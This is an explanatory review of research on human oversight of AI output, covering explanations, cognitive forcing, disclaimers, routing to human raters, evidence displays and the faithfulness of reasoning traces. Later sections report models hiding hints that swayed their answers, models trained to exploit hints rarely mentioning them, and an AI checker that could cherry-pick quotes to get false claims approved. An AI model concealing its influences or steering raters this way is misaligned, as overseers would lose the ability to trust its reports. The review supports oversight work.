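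Even a poor AI can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10% of the time but always gives explanations that reveal whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the AI's right answers and labels the other images without help. Avery's accuracy rises to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55% the same way. Both catch all of the AI's errors, but Blake still mislabels 45% of the images.

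Most tasks don't allow such clean checks, and some checks work in only one direction. If the question is whether a maze has any way out, an explanation whose path crosses a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld suggest showing the shortest path to each exit, though the reader would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

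An explanation can also be plausible when the answer is wrong, as with the film review. If the answer is right but the explanation is bad, the reader may reject the answer, or else has to solve the problem from scratch. Some answers also depend on events that haven't happened yet, so no explanation can prove, for example, that a defendant will commit another crime.

### When a check is worth making

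A simplified rule shows how effort and verifiability fit together. It is an illustration, and none of the experiments tested it. Checking an answer pays when:

chance the AI is wrong × chance a check finds the error × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check finds 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 10 minutes to repair. Checking an answer is worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds. If only 1% of answers are wrong, it is worth up to about 5 seconds. A 30-second check is therefore worthwhile with the first AI but not with the second. As AI becomes more reliable, checks need to be quicker, unless its errors also do more damage. If a missed error takes 1,000 minutes to repair, checking is worth up to 8 minutes even when only 1% of answers are wrong.

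The rule doesn't account for correct answers that an overseer might reject after a bad check. It also assumes the overseer knows the AI's error rate, which is often hard to find out.

Another complication is that the person who spends time checking may not be the person harmed by a missed error. If an overseer is paid by the case and only a patient or customer would be harmed, skipping the check can benefit the overseer even if it is a bad decision overall. The 50-cent bonus in the maze experiment reduced this problem by making each mistake cost the participant more.

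By this rule, someone who accepts a wrong answer may have acted reasonably. Fok and Weld prefer to judge people by whether they relied on whoever was more likely to be right, rather than by how the case turned out. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time accepts an answer from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, which is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. But when an overseer's job is to catch those rare errors, a missed error still does damage, even if the overseer had a good reason for missing it.

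### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

Most explanations from current models are text, which may be easier to check in some tasks than in others. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with visual puzzles and one with LSAT questions. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and people had to work out which pattern completed it.

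In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer after each of these. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| | Right answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

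The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanations raised their confidence by a fifth of a point, a small but statistically significant increase, without improving their accuracy.

The second experiment compared five groups of 20 people on ten hard puzzles each. The AI was right on six of the ten. People without AI got 24.6% right, and those who saw only its answer got 53.5%. Those who also saw a heatmap got 55.0%, and those who instead saw the answer with an explanation written by a language model got 57.0%. The last group saw the probability that the AI gave to each option and got 60.5% right, about the same as the AI alone.

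Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of the AI's errors that people replaced with the right answer. Recovery was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. This gap is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks, because it just missed statistical significance (p = .055) and the two groups saw different puzzles and different AI systems. The written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came from a network called DCNet. One group's errors may therefore have been easier to correct.

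The probabilities could also help decide which puzzles need a person. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and used the person's answer otherwise. They based this on the answers of the 20 people who had seen the probabilities, so the rule still needs a test with new participants.

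In the third experiment, 80 people in four groups each received ten LSAT questions. The AI was again right on six of the ten.

| Help | Right answers | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

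Here the model's explanations helped a great deal. People accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, whereas in Bansal's LSAT experiment they just agreed more often. Each group of 20 people received 80 wrong answers from the model, four per person. People who saw only the model's answers corrected 22 of these. People who also saw its explanations corrected 38, which still left more than half uncorrected.

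Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations help with verbal logic problems because the explanation has the same form as the problem. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument with the argument itself. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn the sentence into shapes and positions and keep them in mind while looking at the grid. The written directions in the maze experiment probably failed for a similar reason.

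The form of the explanation can't fully account for the difference, however, because the experts' explanations, the short ones from Bansal's experiment, were also in words and helped much less. The language model, ChatGPT-5, had instructions to explain how every answer option related to the question. So even when its first choice was wrong, readers could see its comment on the right option, which might have given them a reason to switch. The experiment didn't separate the effect of these comments from that of other differences between the explanations, such as their quality.

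The probabilities were less useful here than in the puzzles because ChatGPT-5 often gave its answer a very high probability whether or not it was right. ChatGPT-5 wrote its probabilities when asked, whereas DCNet's came from its calculations.

All of these groups were small, and the researchers didn't report calculating in advance how many people they needed. They also changed the paper's title and emphasis between versions. The title *The Persuasion Paradox* suits the first puzzle experiment better than the LSAT one, where the most persuasive explanations were also the most helpful. In both comparisons, people did best with the help they rated highest, although the paper concludes that ratings such as trust and clarity are poor guides to performance.

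### Making people think first

Another approach keeps the explanation the same and changes when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by flavor and carbohydrate content. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

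Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, 64% of the first group followed its advice, compared with 48% of the others. The share who picked the right ingredient was 8% in the first group and 27% among the others. But people without any AI got 49% of the same meals right, so making people answer, wait or click first undid only part of the harm.

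Forcing didn't improve performance across all the meals. People chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 33% of the time with forcing and 35% without it. They caught more errors with forcing, but they must also have stopped following some correct suggestions. In terms of the effort account, forcing makes the AI's answer less convenient to accept but no easier to check, which may be why it didn't help in the exercise experiment or the heart-sound trial.

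People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits were clearest among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and these people preferred immediate advice to the forcing designs. If a company lets its overseers choose their interface, they may therefore choose one that helps them less.

Leaving out part of an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This would make sense if explanations help by making checks easier, since the gaps leave the reader with more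 work.

De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most tests of cognitive forcing have lasted a single short session. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds for every case, all day, might spend the time thinking about the case or looking at their phone.

### Disclaimers, highlights and missing answers

A warning takes much less time than a delay. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared a warning with two other changes to advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing the advice, which is one kind of cognitive forcing, so any benefit from the changes was in addition to the effect of answering first.

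One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. A second group saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. A third saw highlights on words the model had given a low probability. The last saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when their first answer differed from the AI's. The d′ values are calculated from the two rates.

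| Advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

All three changes led people to reject wrong advice more often. With highlights or a missing answer, people also seemed to follow correct advice less often, though those drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following correct and wrong advice (p = .04). This evidence is weak because it comes from two questions and several comparisons, and the disclaimer did not improve that balance on the jars.

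In the jar task, leaving the final calculation out of the advice made it harder to use. People spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. The share who moved their estimate toward bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved toward good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%.

All three changes made people rate the advice as less helpful. Highlighting did worst, and also made the advice seem less accurate. A model can give a word a low probability because it could have phrased the sentence differently, even if the claim is true, so the highlights may have drawn readers' attention to the wrong words.

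Like a stated accuracy figure, a disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it can only prompt people to check in whatever ways they already can. They could reread the argument in an LSAT question, but they could check little about the jars because many of the beans were hidden. The researchers also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every time. That would probably happen sooner with a more reliable AI, because people would rarely find an error when they checked.

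## Evidence, reasoning or verdict: what helps people who rate AI output

A disclaimer tells people to check an answer but gives them nothing to check it with. A second AI system can do more, for example by searching the web for evidence about a chatbot's claims, explaining what it concludes from that evidence, and giving a verdict. Whoever runs the system has to decide how much of this to show human raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues compared several options at Google DeepMind.

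### An AI that checks facts

The raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority's judgment as the right answer.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written fact-checks. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, and selects short quotes from the pages it finds. It then explains what the quotes imply about each claim, and gives a verdict on each one and on the whole sentence. In an example about strawberries, it quotes one page on how much vitamin C adults need (40 mg a day) and another on how much 100 g of strawberries contain (58.8 mg). It concludes that strawberries are a good source of the vitamin.

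The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, and about 33 of the runs produced output in the right format. The checker's final verdict was the most common one among those runs, and its confidence was the share of them that gave that verdict. For example, if 30 out of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 91%.

### Sending the hard cases to people

The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, working without it, were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% by majority vote on each sentence. But the checker did much worse when its confidence was low, so the researchers accepted its verdict only when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%.

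Dividing cases in this way is called routing, and it raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone is:

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here the gain from routing is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. Routing helps only if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive and the AI's confidence is good enough to find those cases. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

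### What the raters saw

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the checker could make people better at the hard sentences, even though people already did better on these than the checker did. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people, all of whom could do their own research online.

| Groups | Help from the checker |
|---|---|
| One | None |
| One | Search results only |
| One | Search results and selected quotes |
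| Six | Different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence |
| One | Two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate |

Raters who saw the checker's reasoning also saw its quotes and search results. Every group that received help read a warning that the information could be misleading.

The next table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. The 45% figure is calculated from the other numbers in its row and the checker's accuracy.

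| Help | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Quotes helped people when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but people who saw them agreed with more than half of its mistakes. Adding the checker's confidence made little difference to these results.

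These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.85 without help, 1.18 with quotes, and 0.95 with quotes, reasoning and verdicts. People who saw all three were only slightly better than people without help at telling the checker's right verdicts from its wrong ones. The fuller display mostly made them more willing to agree with the checker. The calculation also works for the raters who saw quotes but no verdicts, because it uses how often their own answers matched the checker's.

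Two displays seemed to have no effect. Raters were right 68.7% of the time when they saw only search results and 64.9% when they saw two opposed outputs. Neither figure differed significantly from 67.3%, and neither group did significantly better or worse, whether the checker was right or wrong. The opposed outputs, which resemble a one-round debate, contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored them.

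Quotes without reasoning were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = .023), and this evidence is modest because the researchers tested nine displays. People who saw quotes without reasoning did significantly better than those who saw opposed outputs or only a verdict with its confidence, but not significantly better than the other groups. There is much stronger evidence that showing reasoning with verdicts made people less accurate when the checker was wrong (p < .001).

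The researchers collected more ratings with this display to see how much the quotes could add to routing. A majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Routing with quotes therefore achieved human-AI complementarity, which is unusual when the AI is much better than people at the task overall.

### Practice and pay

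The benefit did not last. By the third wave of experiments, raters from the same pool had more experience with the task. Without help, they now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard ones, they were right 74.1% of the time, and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

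Experienced raters may have become good enough at searching to find the same evidence themselves, and some less careful raters may have left the pool. Practice probably explains part of the 91.3% result, because the researchers had let earlier participants take part again. In the third wave, routing reached 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they had quotes.

Pay made less difference than in the maze experiments, where a larger reward reduced overreliance. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. Without AI help, raters offered the bonus did better on the sentences the checker got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%). But with or without the bonus, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than raters without help. Trying harder may not be enough when a mistake is hard to see, and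 a fluent summary that goes slightly beyond its source is less obviously wrong than a line through a maze wall.

Raters were also slower with every display than without help. Search results took the longest, and quotes took longer than some of the other displays, possibly because people opened the linked pages. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept AI answers to save effort. If so, it is odd that quotes improved accuracy by getting raters to do more work.

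### When confidence doesn't reveal the errors

Jain later led two larger projects that tried routing and other forms of help on more varied tasks. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. These included questions about science, long stories, obscure facts, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people took part, and the AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

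On the 952 questions used to test routing, a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone that was far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so routing had little room to improve on the AI. The AI's confidence also poorly predicted which questions those were. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

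The second project covered tasks closer to AI safety. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user would prefer. Other items tested knowledge, reasoning and bias.

Combining the raters' answers with the AI's could have improved accuracy more here. A vote among three raters was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. The vote was right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. A perfect router, which always picked the right answer if either had given it, would therefore have scored 78.0%.

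None of the practical routers came close on average. The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of help. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate on that dataset.

On 39 unsafe robot tasks that the raters rightly refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked. A router that relies on consistency would treat such an answer as certain and never send it to a person. Jain's method worked because the fact-checker's answers tended to vary when it was wrong, which may not be true of other models and tasks.

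### Candidate answers and subtasks

Routing sends cases to people but doesn't help them judge. Both projects also tested whether suggesting several possible answers or dividing a question into parts would help.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was unsure. On the test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's first choice was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

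Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. This made little difference. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a deception dataset and 16% of the time when predicting which reply a user would prefer. Raters couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's top one, so its rationale may have been more persuasive, or they may have made the same mistake as the model.

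In one of the deception items, a user asked which statement about eating disorders applied to their demographic group. The chatbot said they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumes the user is male. When the user asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information. All three raters who worked without help recognized this as deceptive. Sonnet favored the reading that the chatbot was truthful, but also listed the correct reading as an alternative. Two of the three raters who saw both readings chose the wrong one.

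The other form of help divided a question into subtasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also change the model's answers. This could direct raters' effort to the subtasks the model was less confident about, but the model left them little to do. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

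Pre-filled subtasks can also make one opinion look like several pieces of evidence. In another item, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences was changing the art. All three raters who worked without help correctly predicted which reply the user had preferred. In its subtasks, Gemini judged which reply validated the concern better and which was better overall, and it picked the other reply both times. All three raters who saw these subtasks chose that reply too.

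The choice of subtasks can leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues found that their version helped on long stories and searchable facts but not on deception. A model asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening might produce only questions about gardening and none about the AI's behavior, so someone could answer them all correctly and still miss the deception.

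### Better on average, worse at catching errors

In Shi's study, neither form of help changed overall accuracy much. The table shows how often a vote among three raters was right. Sonnet provided the candidate answers and Gemini provided the subtasks, so Shi and colleagues compared the results for each form of help with that model's own answers.

| Items | No help | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
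|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Raters without help were right on about 500 of the roughly 1,370 items Sonnet got wrong. With Sonnet's candidate answers, they were right on about 280. Their accuracy on the items Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points, which nearly made up for the loss. With subtasks, accuracy on the items Gemini got right rose by 11.5 points, which was enough to raise the overall average.

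This is a bad trade-off for a company that uses people to correct a model, because the company gains little when raters get the easy items right and the model already does. In the household tasks, raters without help correctly refused 89.7% of unsafe plans that were described in detail. The rate fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Raters with help were better at approving safe plans, but the missed dangers probably matter more for a robot that could injure someone.

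The largest gains came on 120 questions about bias, which Shi and colleagues based on laws and medical sources. On the half of these questions set aside for testing, people were right 37.9% of the time without help, 69.0% with candidate answers and 72.4% with subtasks. Sonnet alone scored 84.5% and Gemini alone scored 72.4%. The help was useful to people who knew little about the subject, but a company could have done at least as well by using either model's answers directly.

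Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They collected the groups' data in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the raters may have differed in ways unrelated to the help. Some groups were also tiny, with only 11 people rating the household tasks without help and 13 answering the bias questions without it.

Another problem with the factual questions was that the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters. On one set of facts, candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because those answers were much worse than the ones a model with search would have given. The lack of search can't explain the missed errors in the deception and household tasks, which didn't depend on it. The same pattern appeared in Jain's experiment, which used a separate pool of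 raters for each display.

### Evidence next to the answer

Jain's most successful display hid the verdict, but most AI products show an answer and its sources together. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 208 people recruited online. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI called each claim true or false, getting half of them wrong, and stated how certain it was.

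All participants could open two short documents that the AI had based its verdict on. One group got no explanation, only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty. Another read reasons for the verdict, and a third read why the AI was more or less certain, for instance because the documents disagreed. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The table shows how they responded, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

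| Explanation | Used right verdict | Declined wrong verdict | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 64.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 60.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 67.9% | 1.03 |

The explanations made no significant difference. People said they had used the evidence for about 68% of their decisions, more often than anything else, and only three people never opened a document. Warren and colleagues suggest that the documents made up for the lack of an explanation. This is plausible, but everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

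The explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Those who had an explanation may have used it as a summary, which saves time if the summary is accurate. People who trusted the AI more also relied more on explanations and less on evidence. An overseer who trusts a system too much may therefore skip the documents that would have corrected that trust.

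The design may have encouraged people to read carefully. The documents were short and opened on the same page, and participants had up to five minutes for each claim. An early version asked whether the claim was true, but people concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI, so the researchers asked them to judge the AI's verdict instead. Overseers who have to open long reports in another window would probably read less.

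In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested answers with explanations and clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Yet Warren and colleagues report that people opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suspect that the links worked partly by looking credible. Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were accurate, so links may not give the same protection when the linked page contains the same mistake as the model's answer.

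Explanations were not always harmful in Kim's experiments. Some contained inconsistencies, and people who noticed these relied less on wrong answers. If a rationale calls a drug safe for children and then warns against giving it to anyone under 12, the reader has a reason to doubt it even without outside evidence. But this only helps when an error produces an inconsistency, which may happen less often as models get better at writing consistent text.

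*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared passages and explanations more directly. People judged AI answers using the source document alone, passages retrieved from it, or an explanation by a language model. Passages and explanations both made people faster without reducing overall accuracy. But people accepted fewer answers with passages and more with explanations, which also made them worse at detecting errors. Finding the right page of a document takes time, which may explain why passages sped people up here while quotes slowed down Jain's raters.

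### Checkable evidence or a hidden verdict?

Jain's best display showed raters quotes they could check and hid the AI's conclusion. Either feature could explain the display's success, and the other groups in the experiment help separate their effects.

Raters who saw only search results, with no conclusion, did no better than people without help, so hiding the conclusion wasn't enough to improve accuracy. Raters improved when the checker also picked out the relevant quotes. The benefit therefore seems to come from the AI doing the tedious work of finding the passages worth reading, which it can do without telling people what to think.

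But checkable quotes weren't enough to prevent harm. Raters who also saw reasoning and verdicts had the same quotes on screen, but caught only about 45% of the checker's errors, compared with 64% for raters who saw the quotes without a conclusion. Some probably read the conclusion and then looked at the quotes less carefully, or with that conclusion in mind.

It's less clear which part of the conclusion reduces accuracy on the checker's mistakes. Accuracy on these was somewhat lower when raters saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, than when they had no help, but neither drop was significant. Accuracy clearly fell when raters saw a verdict together with either reasoning or a confidence score. Reasoning also reveals much of the verdict, since it states what the quotes imply about each claim. No group saw quotes with a verdict but without reasoning, so we can't tell from the experiment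 whether adding only a verdict would have removed the benefit of the quotes.

Warren's and Kim's results suggest that evidence can be useful even when people see the AI's answer. They don't show that seeing the answer is harmless, because all of Warren's participants saw the verdict. Si and colleagues (2023) also found that retrieved passages avoided the overreliance that explanations caused. Jain's experiment is the best test of what happens when people receive the cases an AI finds hardest. The AI's conclusions are least reliable in those cases, so there is little reason to show its conclusions first.

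*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also points out that a rationale can be persuasive without being faithful. But a reader can compare a quote with a claim regardless of why the model chose the quote.

The most sensible design for fact-checking is probably to show raters the evidence, record their judgment, and reveal the AI's verdict only if it differs from theirs. None of these studies tested the last step. Raters who see a different verdict might find their own mistake or abandon a correct judgment. It would be safer to send disagreements to another person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict.

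This design is harder to use for other kinds of oversight. An encyclopedia or a product manual can settle many factual claims, but there may be no outside source that shows whether a chatbot is deceiving someone. The closest equivalent might be contradictory lines in a conversation, or the entries in an agent's log that show which files it opened. Shi and colleagues recommend testing such evidence, but the help in their own study consisted mainly of the model's answers and opinions.

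The AI also influences which evidence people see, even when its verdict is hidden. If a checker searches only for pages that support a claim, a rater may see three accurate quotes for the claim and none against it. Warren and colleagues warn that such cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive. Jain's raters did slightly better with quotes even when the checker was wrong, so its selection can't have been badly misleading on the whole. But a model trying to get a false claim approved might select quotes differently. Raters can partly protect themselves by searching at least once for evidence against the claim.

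## Exam problems with errors: reading a model's step-by-step reasoning

An overseer can look up how much vitamin C strawberries contain, but probably not the answer to a new physics problem. For such a problem, the overseer may have little to go on except the model's own working. Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, in which they restate the problem, try approaches and check results. An overseer who can see the trace can look for mistakes in it.

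### Traces and summaries

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. A trace can therefore influence the answer that follows it, unlike a rationale written afterwards. Traces also look like a person's scratch work. While solving an integral, DeepSeek-R1 stated a rule, wrote "But wait: Is that property always valid? Let's check", and then derived the rule again.

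Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suspect that readers see such familiar phrases and conclude that the model must have reasoned its way to a correct answer. These readers treat the trace as a record of where the answer came from, which it may not be. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces that didn't need to make sense to a reader.

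Most users of commercial models never see the trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, customers can get only a summary written by a different model, and newer models omit even that unless a developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of hidden traces and optional summaries. DeepSeek-R1 provides its full traces, so researchers often use it.

A model's trace may not reflect what led the model to its answer, and the summary an overseer reads may not reflect the trace. For example, a summary of a long calculation could easily leave out the line with the mistake.

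### Do traces mention what changed the answer?

Researchers often test whether a trace is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The Anthropic researchers also found that models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

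Young repeated the test with 12 models whose developers have published them for anyone to run. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
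| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Traces were least likely to acknowledge the model's supposed earlier answer or an expert's opinion. An overseer would want to know about these influences, because a model that defers to whoever sounds authoritative will repeat that person's mistakes.

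The percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests this was because the hints were more explicit and the judge counted more statements as acknowledgments, and that the model may also have changed. A second way of judging the same traces gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 98.9% and 68.3%.

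Young also used a rougher keyword search to compare traces with the final answers that users see. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, but the instructions asked the models to choose an option, not to say what had influenced them. Whatever the cause, an overseer who reads only the answer would usually miss the hint. Young examined full traces, so the results don't show how often a summary of a trace would still mention the hint.

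Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful traces on prompts without them. One warning sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to write long traces were more faithful, but not entirely.

Nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to compare a trace with, so *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes all current measures of faithfulness as proxies. One such measure, in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), is whether a trace helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a similar question. This measure resembles the prediction test for overseers.

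### Checking steps that may not have produced the answer

As with the factors of 391 in the answer-key example, an unfaithful trace can still help an overseer check an answer. So can a summary of one. Anthropic's guide gives the example of finding the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. The summary of Claude's reasoning contains three lines:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

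Anyone who knows the method can use these lines to confirm that the answer is 21, even though a second model wrote them.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats whether a trace is faithful and whether its steps are valid as separate questions. Faithfulness also seems to be a poor predictor of whether an answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across several models and question sets.

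Traces can also be useful without being shown to be faithful. For example, a November 2026 position paper, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describes a small test in which a monitor used traces to correctly identify which answers a hint had changed.

Valid steps are enough only when they amount to a proof, so faithfulness matters most where the steps are hardest to check. If a model recommends rejecting a job applicant because the applicant "seems less suited to the team", the overseer can't check that step as they would check a multiplication. The recommendation might really depend on the applicant's age, and if the trace doesn't mention age, the overseer has no reason to look into it.

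Readers are also poor at working out which steps in a model's reasoning affected later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured these effects and asked people to identify the steps responsible. People were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. An overseer can still check whether one line follows logically from another, but an overseer who reads only the steps that look important may skip the ones that affected later steps.

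### Exam problems that people couldn't solve

Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces help people who can't easily check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems from the JEE Advanced, a very difficult entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. The participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, but most were unlikely to solve the problems.

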